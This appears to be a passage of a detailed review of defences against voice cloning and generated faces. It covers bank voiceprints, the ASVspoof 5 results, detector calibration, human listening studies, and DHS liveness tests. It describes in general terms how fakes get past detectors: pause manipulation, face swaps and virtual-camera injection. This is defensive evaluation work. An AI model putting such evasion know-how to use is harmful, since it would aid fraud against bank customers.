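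Regulators that have stepped in did so over privacy, and requiring customers' consent does not stop cloned voices. Biometric Update's *Biggest ever deletion of biometric IDs from a state-held database* reported that HMRC had to delete a huge number of voiceprints in 2019 because of how it had collected them, and then continued with a compliant version. Switzerland's data protection commissioner, the FDPIC (2025), ordered the bank PostFinance to get customers' express consent and to delete voiceprints made without it. PostFinance defended voice recognition as quick and popular, and planned to ask callers for a spoken "yes" from 2026.

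### Should banks phase them out?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks banks should already have stopped accepting voiceprints. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he said that AI had "fully defeated" them, and PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections* quoted him as terrified that some institutions still accept them. "Fully" is an exaggeration, because the verifier in Hong and colleagues' test rejected more than half of one system's clones. But it accepted nearly half, which is too many for a security check, so Altman is right that banks should stop relying on voiceprints.

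ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, makes a milder proposal. Its *To Do* (2024) proposes that financial regulators forbid banks from relying solely on a voice, which would let them keep it as one signal among several. Jim Mortensen, a fraud adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, told American Banker much the same. He recommends combining a voice with a PIN or a security question, while also using deepfake detection and monitoring how customers type and swipe.

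Voiceprints catch ordinary criminals, which is the best argument for keeping them. HSBC UK (2021) credited its system with protecting almost £249 million of customers' money from telephone fraudsters in a year. HSBC UK (2020) explained that the bank also checks incoming calls against a library of known fraudsters' voices, so it may recognise a thief who calls about many accounts. The £249 million is the bank's own figure from before cloning became easy, and it doesn't show how much of the money a different check would have saved. The library also can't recognise a thief who speaks through a clone. But many thieves still don't use clones, and a bank that dropped voiceprints would lose whatever protection it has against them.

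Accessibility is another reason to keep voice checks. *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (Shearman, 2026), a short briefing without data, warns that removing them would be hardest on people who depend on them because they find passwords or devices difficult. That is plausible, but voiceprints exclude other people. HMRC's work only in English, and some disabled callers cannot record one. Lloyds advises customers who use a speech synthesiser not to enrol, because some of these machines share the same voice, which could be a security risk. Voice cloning creates a similar risk for customers who use their own voice, because an attacker can copy it.

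Whether a voiceprint is "one signal among several" depends on how the company combines the checks. Suppose an attacker can answer the security questions for 20% of accounts and pass the voice check with a clone for 50%, and that the two outcomes are independent. If callers must pass both checks, the attacker gets into 10% of accounts. If either check is enough, the attacker gets into 60%.

HMRC and Lloyds both let callers use their voice instead of answering security questions, and both fall back on other questions or a password when the voice does not match. An attacker can therefore choose the easier route. A voiceprint used this way cannot make an account harder to enter than the questions alone would, unless the organisation treats a failed match as a warning.

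Requiring a PIN as well as the voice, as Schwab may do for risky transactions, is much better than checking the voice alone. It is least useful in account recovery, because a customer who has forgotten the PIN cannot supply it, and the company has only the voice to judge.

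## How well do detectors recognise synthetic speech they have not met before?

A voiceprint system needs an anti-spoofing detector to stop good clones, but the one that Hong and colleagues built did far worse on cloning systems that were new to it. Their test was small. ASVspoof 5, a 2024 contest, was a much larger test, with 53 teams and more than half a million fake recordings in the evaluation.

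### How a modern detector is built

Like Hong and colleagues' detector, most current detectors combine a large pretrained speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, with a small classifier that turns the model's features into a score.

*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri, 2025) describes a simple design of this kind from Intel. The software filters the sound to roughly the frequency range of an ordinary phone call and processes 3.5 seconds at a time. The speech model turns each segment into a series of vectors, which are averaged into one. A classifier with three small layers then converts that average into two scores, one for genuine speech and one for fake. Training on labelled examples adjusts both the speech model and the classifier, but the speech model's learning rate is a thousand times lower, so it changes only slightly. More elaborate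 classifiers made no significant difference, which suggests that most of the ability to detect fakes comes from the pretrained speech model.

Older detectors learned only from labelled examples and, according to Lopez and colleagues, tended to pick up incidental features of the training data, such as the length of silences or sounds at very high frequencies. Detectors with a pretrained model rely mainly on frequencies between 0.1 and 2.4 kHz, the core of human speech, and phone calls preserve most of that range.

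### Which traces give a fake away

*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) compares three detectors that share the same speech model but have different classifiers. All three perform similarly on the ASVspoof 5 recordings, with equal error rates between 4.0% and 5.3%. The researchers calculated which moments of a recording pushed each detector's score towards "fake", and three of the researchers examined the most influential moments in 100 recordings.

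The three detectors used quite different evidence. One depended mostly on pauses and background noise, and treated unusually clean silence as a sign of synthesis. Another used individual speech sounds, such as a distorted "s". The third used the edges of words and gaps in the frequency range. All three tended to treat a natural breath as a sign of genuine speech, so a generator that imitates breathing well can mislead them.

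To check this, Staněk and colleagues altered the speech model's internal representation of the pauses in fake speech to resemble that of pauses in genuine speech. At its existing threshold, the detector that depended on pauses then accepted 99.99% of the fakes, up from 4%. Results for the detector that used speech sounds barely changed. The first detector's equal error rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%, because nearly all its scores had moved in the same direction and a new threshold would still have separated most fakes from genuine speech. A company that had fixed its threshold beforehand would therefore have let almost every fake through, despite the small rise in equal error rate.

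### How ASVspoof 5 works

The earlier contests mostly used recordings of about 100 people, made in a studio-quality chamber. For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues took recordings of almost 2,000 people from LibriVox, a website where volunteers record audiobooks, usually at home on their own equipment. No speaker appears in more than one of the training, development and evaluation sets.

The training set contains fakes from eight methods, and the development set, which teams use to tune their entries, contains fakes from eight more. The evaluation set contains fakes from sixteen methods, none of which appears in the training set. Seven of the sixteen are adversarial, meaning their makers processed the fake speech further to mislead a detector, a voiceprint system or both. The organisers also reduced differences in volume, length and opening silence between genuine and fake recordings, because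 a detector could otherwise rely on those differences instead of signs of synthesis.

The sixteen methods are not all entirely new, because about half modify or reuse a method from the development set. A team could therefore tune its detector on fakes similar to those in the final test, which a bank facing a new generator cannot do.

The contest has two tracks. In the first, a detector decides only whether a recording is genuine. In the second, a complete voice login system must also decide whether the speaker is the right person. Each track has a closed condition, in which teams may train their detectors only on the contest's data, and an open condition, in which they may add outside data and pretrained speech models. Outside data must not overlap with the evaluation set. The closed condition allows designs to be compared fairly, but systems built for the open condition are closer to what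 a company would buy.

### What each mistake costs

The first track ranks teams by the weighted sum of the two error rates introduced earlier, which the organisers call a detection cost function and write as

DCF = β · P(miss) + P(false alarm), with β ≈ 1.90.

The detector's target is genuine speech, so a miss is a genuine recording that it rejects, and a false alarm is a fake that it accepts. The names are easy to misread because airport security uses them the other way round, where a miss is a weapon that the scanner fails to find.

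Wang and colleagues get β from two assumptions, that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine one. The average cost per recording is then

0.95 × 1 × P(miss) + 0.05 × 10 × P(false alarm) = 0.95 · P(miss) + 0.5 · P(false alarm).

Dividing by 0.5 gives the formula, with β = 1.9. Accepting a fake does more harm than rejecting genuine speech, but genuine speech is nineteen times as common, so a given rate of false rejection does more harm overall than the same rate of false acceptance.

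A system that accepts every recording makes no misses and has a false alarm rate of 100%, which gives it a cost of exactly 1 on this scale. A detector that scores 1 or more is therefore no better than having no detector.

The contest reports this cost in two ways. The minimum cost uses the best threshold for the evaluation data, which nobody could know in advance. The actual cost uses a threshold that the organisers fixed beforehand. These are some of the results for the first track:

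| Entry | Equal error rate | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' better baseline (closed) | 29.1% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Best team (closed) | 8.6% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Best team (open) | 2.6% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Third-best team (open) | 3.4% | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The baseline, a design that had done well in earlier contests, failed badly on the new recordings. Pretrained speech models also clearly helped, since the best team's equal error rate in the open condition was less than a third of that in the closed one.

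In the second track, the organisers' voiceprint system without a detector had a minimum cost of 0.69, on a similar scale where accepting everyone scores 1. The lowest cost for a complete system was 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.08 in the open one. Wang and colleagues report that the best open-condition system combined one voiceprint verifier with twelve detectors. The top teams all used more detectors than verifiers, which fits the view that detecting spoofed speech is now harder than verifying the speaker.

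### The winner that accepted everything

The best detector in the open condition had the lowest minimum detection cost of any entry in the first track, but its actual detection cost was 1.00, and it accepted every fake at the preset threshold.

The fault was in its calibration, which is how well a score measures the strength of the evidence. The organisers had set their threshold for scores that are log-likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the recording would be if it were genuine than if it were fake, and the score is the natural logarithm of that ratio. Given how the contest weighted errors, a detector should accept a recording when the ratio is above 1/1.9, or about 0.53, so the organisers set the threshold at the logarithm of that number, about −0.64.

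The winning team's scores ran from 0 to 1 instead. They ranked the recordings very well, with genuine speech usually near the top, but their range meant that all of them were above −0.64.

This was a common problem. Fourteen of the 34 entries in the open condition had an actual cost of exactly 1.00, including three of the top four. The third-best team had converted its scores properly, and its actual cost was 0.14, so its entry would have been a far better choice than the other three for a company that wanted to install a detector as delivered.

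It would be unfair to make too much of this, because the rules encouraged calibrated scores but did not require them, and the ranking ignored calibration. Poor calibration can also be very simple to fix. When Wang and colleagues replaced each of the winner's scores *y* with log(*y*/(1 − *y*)), the costs fell dramatically. But the conversion works well only if the recordings in use resemble those that the developers used to check it, and recordings of real callers may not.

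### Codecs and an old synthesiser

A codec compresses sound for storage or transmission, and almost every phone call passes through one. The organisers therefore ran some of the genuine and fake speech in the evaluation data through several codecs.

The hardest codec was Encodec, which uses one neural network to compress speech into a compact code and another to rebuild the sound. In the closed condition, the best team had a minimum cost of 0.35 on these recordings and the runner-up 0.55. Codecs that keep only the narrow frequency band of a traditional phone line were the next hardest. Pretrained models again helped greatly, and in the open condition the top three teams stayed below 0.2 even on Encodec.

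Neural codecs cause trouble for detectors because they rebuild speech from a code, much as many speech generators do in their last step, and so leave similar traces on genuine speech. Software that removes background noise with a neural network may do the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difference between genuine and fake speech is shrinking and that researchers will have to reconsider what counts as a fake. A real customer calling a support line could therefore seem partly synthetic if the call is badly compressed or their headset removes noise.

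Two other groups found that compression makes genuine speech in particular harder to recognise. One of the detectors that Lopez and colleagues trained on older data was almost perfect on every attack in ASVspoof 5, and its errors came from compressed genuine recordings. Staněk and colleagues' detectors consistently rated heavily compressed genuine speech as likely to be fake. Training on ASVspoof 5 data with added noise, room echo and other distortions lowered the Intel group's equal error rate from 7.7% to 3.6%, better than any single-model entry in the contest. Adding Encodec itself to the training data hardly helped.

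In the closed condition, the hardest fakes to detect came from MaryTTS, an old system that joins short pieces of recorded speech, while two modern voice cloners were among the easiest. In the open condition, MaryTTS was one of the easiest. A likely explanation is that the training set contained only fakes from neural networks, so detectors with no other data learned the traces that neural networks leave, which joined pieces of real speech don't have. A pretrained model was trained on enough natural speech to detect the unnatural joins.

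The fakes that were hardest to detect in the open condition came from YourTTS, a free cloning system that wasn't especially new either. It was published in 2022, and the development set included a version of it. Adversarial fakes were generally harder to detect than ordinary ones in both conditions, but by much less in the open one.

How well a detector recognises a fake depends heavily on its training data, and the age or quality of the generator is a poor predictor. A company that tests a detector only on the latest cloning software could miss a weakness to speech from a fifteen-year-old generator.

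### The same detectors on other recordings

After the contest, Wang and colleagues invited the five best teams in the open condition of the first track to test their detectors on six other collections of recordings, and four accepted. Each collection supplied 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings. Five of the collections came from ASVspoof contests. The sixth, In-the-Wild, contains speech by celebrities and politicians from social media and video sites.

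| Test recordings | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone codecs | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, media codecs | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9% to 14.7% |

Nineteen of the twenty results outside ASVspoof 5 were above 10%. The exception was one detector's 6.9% on In-the-Wild. The same detector also had the worst result in the table, 26.6% on the 2019 recordings.

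These figures are also optimistic, because an equal error rate is calculated with a threshold chosen separately for each collection. The detectors would probably have made more mistakes with one threshold for all of them.

New generators cannot be the reason for the decline, because all the other contest collections are older than ASVspoof 5. The detectors got at least a tenth of the 2015 recordings wrong, even though fakes from that year sound crude today. The genuine speech was also unfamiliar, because the teams had tuned their detectors on home recordings of audiobooks and the older contests used studio speech. The test cannot separate the effects of unfamiliar fakes and unfamiliar genuine speech, but a bank would face both, since its callers don't sound like people reading audiobooks and its attackers choose their own software.

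Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection*, tested how detectors' accuracy depends on which fakes they are trained on. They used the 2019 contest's training set, which has six kinds of fake, four of them from text-to-speech systems. They removed two of those four at a time and retrained the detectors, keeping the genuine speech and the evaluation set the same. With all six kinds, a detector with a pretrained speech model had an equal error rate of 0.56%. Five of the six possible removals left the rate at about 1.5% or lower, but the sixth raised it to 17.8%. Two older designs without a pretrained model also did worst after that removal.

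A detector can depend on a couple of examples without its developers knowing, because the average over the full set looks excellent. Adding more data helps only up to a point. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on seven combinations of contest data and tested it on fourteen collections. Its equal error rate over all fourteen collections combined never fell below 12.6%.

### Has the gap narrowed by 2026?

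*Speech DF Arena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks detectors on fourteen collections of recordings, and noted that many did well on some collections but struggled on unfamiliar ones. The leading detectors have since improved greatly. In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) compare the systems on the leaderboard at the end of October 2026. With a single threshold for all fourteen collections, the best commercial detectors have equal error rates of about 1.5% to 2.3%. *Teffic-Audio* (2026), which describes one of these detectors, reports that it classifies 98.5% of the recordings correctly. Xiao and Dang's own two detectors, both free to download, have equal error rates of 2.1% for the larger and 4.4% for the smaller. The best free detector from any other group has a rate of 9.5%.

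Those scores do not show how well the leading detectors recognise fakes they were not trained on. The commercial companies don't disclose their training data. Xiao and Dang do. Their larger detector differs from the smaller one mainly in that it was trained on twelve more collections, and they report that it improved most where the added training data came from the same source as the test. The error fell from 5.0% to 0.1% on the Codecfake collection, but rose slightly on ASVspoof 5 and In-the-Wild.

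The smaller detector's results are better evidence of how well detectors recognise unfamiliar synthetic speech. Ten of the fourteen tests come from outside the ASVspoof contests, and the detector had no training data from eight of those. Wang and colleagues tested their older detector on the same eight collections, also without training on them. For each collection, the table shows the best result from the older detector's seven training combinations, which favours it in the comparison.

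| Unfamiliar test collection | Older detector, best result | Xiao and Dang's smaller detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-or-Real | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Codecfake | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| ADD 2022, track 1 | 24.1% | 14.1% |
| ADD 2022, track 3 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| ADD 2023, round 1 | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| ADD 2023, round 2 | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| SONAR | 15.5% | 5.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The newer detector is better on seven of the eight collections, often by a wide margin, so the gap has narrowed, but its error rate is still above 10% on two of them. Some of the gain comes from broader training, which included fakes similar to those in Codecfake. Several of the collections are also years old, so results on them are weak evidence of how well it would detect the voice cloners of late 2026.

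Setting a threshold is also still a problem. When Xiao and Dang applied one threshold across sixteen collections, their larger detector labelled 92.9% of genuine Russian audiobook recordings as fake. It could separate genuine from fake speech within the Russian recordings with an error below 2%, but all the scores were shifted relative to the shared threshold. The smaller detector, trained on far less data, wrongly rejected at most 3.1% of genuine speech in any language. More data had made the larger detector more accurate on average but useless for some speakers at the shared threshold. Xiao and Dang recommend choosing the threshold using genuine speech from the language and setting where the detector will work. A bank can do this fairly easily because it has plenty of recordings of real customers.

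Detectors do much worse on recordings from social media. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected over 24,000 clips of 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms. They tested eleven detectors and found equal error rates of 40% to 50%, where guessing would give 50%. One detector's rate rose from 0.15% on the 2019 contest to 49% on the social media clips. Changing the training data helped somewhat, but the best of eight training sets still gave an error of 27.7%.

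There are reasons to discount these figures. Most of the detectors were trained on data from the 2019 contest or similar data, and the commercial leaders of 2026 were not among them. The researchers also labelled some clips as fake because the person was saying something wildly out of character, a sensible method that can mislabel real clips. And one of the eleven detectors had an error of 40% even on the 2019 contest, where Xiao and Dang list the same design at 0.23%, so something was probably wrong with that setup. Still, the other ten detectors also failed. Until someone runs the 2026 leaders on these clips, their leaderboard scores are weak evidence of how well they detect fake speech in the wild.

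General-purpose audio language models, which an AI support agent might use to process speech directly, are bad at judging whether a caller is real. Xiao and Dang asked six of them whether recordings were genuine, and the models' average accuracy was between 52% and 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2026) offer an explanation in *Spooftral*. They trained a simple classifier on the internal features of Voxtral, an audio language model, and its equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 was 9.8% with features from before the language-model layers and 19.1% with features from after them. Those layers work out what a person is saying, and in doing so they weaken the acoustic traces of synthesis. After special training, the same model reached 4.3%. Xiao and Dang's detectors are also audio language models with special training, so the approach works, but a company can't expect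 its support agent to detect synthetic speech without that training.

### Can people hear the difference?

Staff on support lines have always judged callers partly by voice. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a controlled experiment on whether listeners mistake a cloned voice for the person it copies. They collected conversational recordings of 100 American public figures and cloned the voices with a commercial system. Each of 1,290 listeners heard a real recording followed by a second recording, and said whether both came from the same speaker. In more than three-quarters of the trials, the listener did not identify the first speaker.

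| Second recording | Share of "same speaker" answers |
|---|---|
| The same person, another real recording | 69% |
| A clone of that person | 59% |
| A different person of similar background, age and sex | 26% |

A clone was therefore only ten points less convincing than the real person. The clones were imperfect, but the listeners were also poor at recognising real people, rejecting nearly a third of the genuine pairs. Tang and Groh suggest that a model which judges voices as people do could flag the clones that sound like somebody else, but if it copied human judgment closely, it would also flag many real customers.

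Listeners may do better when asked only whether a voice is real. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested this with an online game in which 1,768 people gave 35,532 answers. Each round played one clip, with an even chance that it was fake, and the fakes came from 138 systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the genuine clips, while a detector running alongside them was right 94.5% of the time. Players had the most trouble with fakes from commercial voice generators, catching only 61.3% of them. They improved slightly with practice, from an average of 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen.

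In a similar game in 2021, players identified 72.9% of the fakes and 72.7% of the genuine clips. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. They may be right, but the clips also changed. The earlier fakes, and probably the genuine clips, came from the 2019 contest, which used studio recordings. The new game included genuine speech from social media and home-recorded audiobooks, which could sound fake even to listeners who are no more suspicious than before. The choice of fakes also favoured those that had fooled earlier players, so 71.2% may understate how well people identify typical fakes.

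Other experiments mostly agree that people do somewhat better than chance. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) notes that a large share of earlier studies found human accuracy between 60% and 80%. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that people recognised generated voices as generated only about 60% of the time, and mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. This is higher than Tang and Groh's figure, perhaps because the clones or recordings were different. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listening to scam calls were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but the study had only 22 listeners.

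All these listeners knew that some of the voices might be fake, and most only had to listen. A support worker would probably catch fewer fakes, because they also have a problem to solve and a queue of callers, nearly all of them genuine.

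## Do selfie and liveness checks stop generated faces?

A selfie check gives a company more to examine than a phone call does. The software receives pictures of the customer, can prompt the customer to move, and can sometimes inspect the device that took the pictures. The best products are good at rejecting fakes that an attacker holds up to the camera. Public tests provide much less data on fakes that bypass the camera, which is the kind of attack where generated video is most useful.

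### From selfie to decision

The customer opens the company's app or website and lets it use the camera. Once a face is centred and large enough, the software takes a picture or a short video. It also needs a reference photo. A bank may ask the customer to photograph a driving licence and then crop the portrait from that image, while Meta uses photos from the user's profile.

According to *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025), the liveness check usually runs before the face comparison, so that the software compares only faces that have passed. The software then compares embeddings of the selfie and the reference photo, much as a voiceprint system compares voices. A good generated face should pass that comparison, so the liveness check has to stop it.

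### Matching works well against strangers

Much of the public evidence on commercial products comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), a series of tests that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) held in 2025 at the Maryland Test Facility. Separate tracks tested face matching, liveness checks and document validation. DHS publishes each company's results under a code name, but several of the more successful companies have identified themselves.

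In the matching track, 16 systems compared smartphone selfies of 1,632 volunteers with photos on identity documents, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that ten systems met all of DHS's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals. Three systems failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs. A researcher at the test facility thought poor configuration or trouble processing the images might be the cause. Some systems also struggled to crop the portrait from the document.

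The best systems almost never confused two randomly chosen people. Paravision, one of the five that met the goals, reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, or about one in 300,000. The median system falsely matched impostors who resembled the document's owner in characteristics such as age and sex about 11 times as often as randomly chosen impostors, and only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate for similar impostors acceptably low. Shufti, another of the five, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of this kind, or one in 5,000. The higher rate is more realistic, because a thief with several stolen licences can choose the closest likeness.

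Although Biometric Update's headline calls these comparisons "spoof attacks", the impostors were other people showing their own faces, not copies of the customer's.

### Passive and active liveness checks

A passive liveness check judges pictures the camera has already taken, while an active one asks the user to do something in real time, such as blink or turn their head (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*). Some active checks also flash colours on the phone's screen and look for their reflection on the face.

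A passive check can detect the edge of a photograph, the pixel pattern of a screen, or an odd border where a generated face meets a real neck. The customer doesn't have to do anything, so the check is quick and easy to use. But it can't test whether the person can respond, so a recording of the real customer may pass.

An active check can defeat a recording by asking for a movement that the attacker could not have predicted. It is less effective against a live face swap, in which a real camera films the attacker and software replaces the face before the video reaches the check. When the attacker turns their head, the generated face turns too. The attacks that Kurmankhojayev and colleagues try to detect include live face swaps and still images that an attacker manipulates during the session.

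Checks that flash coloured light from the screen are harder to fool, because the right colour has to appear on the right parts of the generated face at the right moment. A face swap might still pass, since it starts with video of a real face lit by that screen and may preserve some of the reflection. How much it preserves probably varies between swapping tools.

### Eighteen systems against photos, screens and masks

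The RIVR liveness track tested six active and twelve passive systems. It measured how often each system accepted an attack (the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER) and how often it rejected a genuine user (the bona fide presentation classification error rate, or BPCER). DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each rate. It also measured speed and, for active systems, user satisfaction.

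Paravision (2026), which also entered this track, describes three classes of attack. Class A attacks were cheap and included printed photos and recordings played on a screen. Class B attacks took more effort and used masks or cut-out photos. Class C attacks used specialised hardware or more expensive methods. The test had 645 volunteers and used three models of smartphone.

Most of the liveness detection systems tested let through too many attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only four of the eighteen met at least the minimum threshold for stopping attacks: three of the six active systems and one of the twelve passive ones. The passive systems did better at accepting genuine users, with eight meeting that threshold, compared with two of the active ones.

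These are the results of the three companies with the strongest claims:

| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Identy.io, active | 0% | 6% |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | about 0.5% |

Identy.io's system was the only one to stop every attack, but it missed the 5% threshold for rejecting genuine users, as Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reported. Only Idemia's and Paravision's systems met every threshold. Both would fall well within NIST's 7% limit for successful spoofing attempts, though NIST applies that limit to the whole check, not just liveness. Paravision says the runner-up among the passive systems had eight times Paravision's error rate, which would put the runner-up's at about 14%.

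A company choosing a product should be careful when comparing passive and active systems. The facility tested passive systems on pictures it had already collected, and active systems through the whole process with live users, according to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). Paravision's claim that its system was about ten times as fast as Idemia's compares 2.3 seconds of software running time with 23 seconds that include the user's time. A passive check is surely quicker for customers, but this ratio does not measure how much quicker.

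Aware, an American vendor, entered one active and one passive system. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that the active system blocked all class A and B attacks and the passive system blocked all class C attacks. Since only Identy.io's system blocked every attack, Aware's active system must have accepted at least one class C attack. The passive system missed the threshold for stopping attacks, so it must have accepted a fair number of the cheaper class A or B attacks. An expensive fake is not always the hardest for software to detect, just as an old speech synthesiser gave some voice detectors more trouble than modern cloning systems did.

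Results also varied widely in a similar DHS trial in 2024. One system accepted 88% of the attacks that used screens and printouts, while the median was 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The term "liveness check" therefore covers both products that an attacker could beat with a printed photo and products that resisted everything the testers tried, and a customer using one has no way of knowing which kind it is.

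### Genuine users in poor light

Security depends partly on how well a liveness check works for genuine customers, because a company that gets too many complaints may loosen the check. Howard and colleagues, who include staff of the laboratory behind the DHS tests, tested this on nine passive systems, eight of them already in commercial use, using selfies taken in September 2024 from 634 paid volunteers. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users.

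The volunteers took selfies in three settings. In the first, staff guided them in good office light. In the second, staff guided them in very dim light. In the third, the light was good, but an app took the picture automatically and nobody helped, as in an ordinary selfie check.

| Setting | Systems that rejected under 3% on every phone | Predicted rejections for a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Good light, with staff | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
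| Good light, app only | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Very dim light, with staff | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

Some systems did far worse than the averages. One rejected nobody in good light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of the selfies taken on an iPhone and 4% of those taken on a Samsung phone. Another rejected 44% of Samsung selfies even in good light with staff helping. The dim setting was harsher than most living rooms in the evening, so a company should not expect a 66% rejection rate in normal use. The app-only result is more worrying, because nearly everyone takes these selfies using only the app.

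Howard and colleagues did not test attacks, but they explain how unreliable rejection rates could make attacks easier. Genuine users far outnumber attackers, so a company will feel pressure to loosen the system until customers stop complaining. The looser setting then applies everywhere, including in good light, where the system had been working well. A company could reduce that pressure by choosing a system that works in bad light or by telling people to turn on a lamp.

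Active checks also make errors with genuine users, especially older ones. In the 2024 trial, their error rates were 9% for volunteers aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update. Paravision, which sells a passive alternative and so benefits from the finding, says DHS again found higher error rates among older users for some active systems in 2025. This gap is a problem for account recovery because people who fail the selfie check may have no other way into their accounts.

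### Did the tests include deepfakes?

DHS said the 2025 liveness track was about impostors using "high-resolution photographs, displays, face masks, and other techniques", in a release quoted by Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. The article also mentions deepfakes, but not in a quotation from DHS. Paravision's description of the three attack classes does not mention deepfakes or injection either.

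The one contrary claim comes from Incode, a vendor that did well in the document track. Incode says that track covered deepfake presentation attacks and resistance to injection. Other accounts describe it as a test of document validation, and the results Incode published from it are error rates for documents. The claim is probably a mistake, or a generous description of the whole programme.

The testers may still have played a generated face on a screen. Facephi, a vendor that took part in the 2024 trial, lists video shown on a screen among that trial's attacks. Many liveness checks could recognise the screen whether the video was real or generated. The RIVR results are therefore some evidence about deepfakes held up to a camera, but not about deepfakes fed directly to the software.

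In September 2026, DHS announced that it was expanding RIVR to "explicitly target" deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026). It opened applications in stages for document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, and for sharing deepfake data. If the new round includes injected video, it could provide the comparison between vendors that is missing today.

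### What a liveness certificate covers

A vendor's system can stop every attack in an independent test and still have no defence against injection. Testers place photos, screens and masks in front of a working camera, and a system can catch all of these using clues, such as glare, that injected video lacks.

The liveness check might not run at all. If it is designed to run on the customer's phone and send only its result to the company, an attacker who controls the phone can try to send a false result. Security Magazine warns of this possibility, saying that injected content may never trigger the controls at the point of capture. Running the check on the company's server avoids this problem, but the check still has to assess whatever video arrives.

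Vendors usually advertise tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. It defines the two error rates and how to measure them, but it does not set a pass mark or cover injection. Private laboratories add their own levels of difficulty. Identy.io's announcement equates Levels 1 and 2 with RIVR's classes A and B, so a certificate at those levels would not show how well a product detects class C attacks. Identy.io, the company with the perfect score, also treats the detection of deepfakes and injection as separate layers of defence. That position is sensible, and buyers should take it seriously.

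A test under the standard can also be small. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes one that used 150 fake samples and 50 genuine ones from six people. Even if a system rejected all 150 fakes, its actual rate of accepting fakes could be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is larger than that because the calculation assumes independent attempts, and these attempts reused the same few faces and masks.

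Vendors also pay for their own laboratory tests and don't have to publicise failures. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* recommends RIVR as a buying guide and treats tests by laboratories such as iBeta as a baseline. Paravision had just done very well in RIVR, so it had a reason to favour it. But RIVR puts many products through the same test and, unlike a certificate, shows how many fall short, even though it doesn't name them.

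In 2024 the European standards body CEN published a separate technical specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099. It describes ways of injecting biometric data and how to evaluate defences against them. ISO began work on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456. Buyers can therefore ask for an injection test as well as a presentation-attack test, and should ask which of the two a vendor means by "deepfake protection". The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, also certifies face verification products. Its *Battling deepfakes with certified identity verification* says accredited laboratories do the testing, and Security Magazine says the programme covers resistance to deepfakes.

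### Checking where the video came from

Since injected video may look flawless, a company can check where it came from. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the identity verification company Verigram built a detector for virtual cameras. A virtual camera is software that the device treats as a camera but that can supply any video. People also use virtual cameras for innocent reasons, such as blurring the background of a video call, so finding one does not prove fraud.

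The simplest defence, rejecting known virtual cameras by name, would miss most attacks. In 2,078 of the 2,812 attack sessions that the researchers collected (about 74%), the camera's name was missing or disguised, or did not identify the software.

Their detector tests how the camera behaves rather than checking its name. During the selfie, the website requests several changes to the camera's settings, then records what the camera reports, what it actually delivers and how long each change takes. A physical camera often needs a moment to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one can respond almost at once. A virtual camera may also report a change that it has not made. None of these differences is reliable on its own across all browsers and devices, so a machine-learning model combines them.

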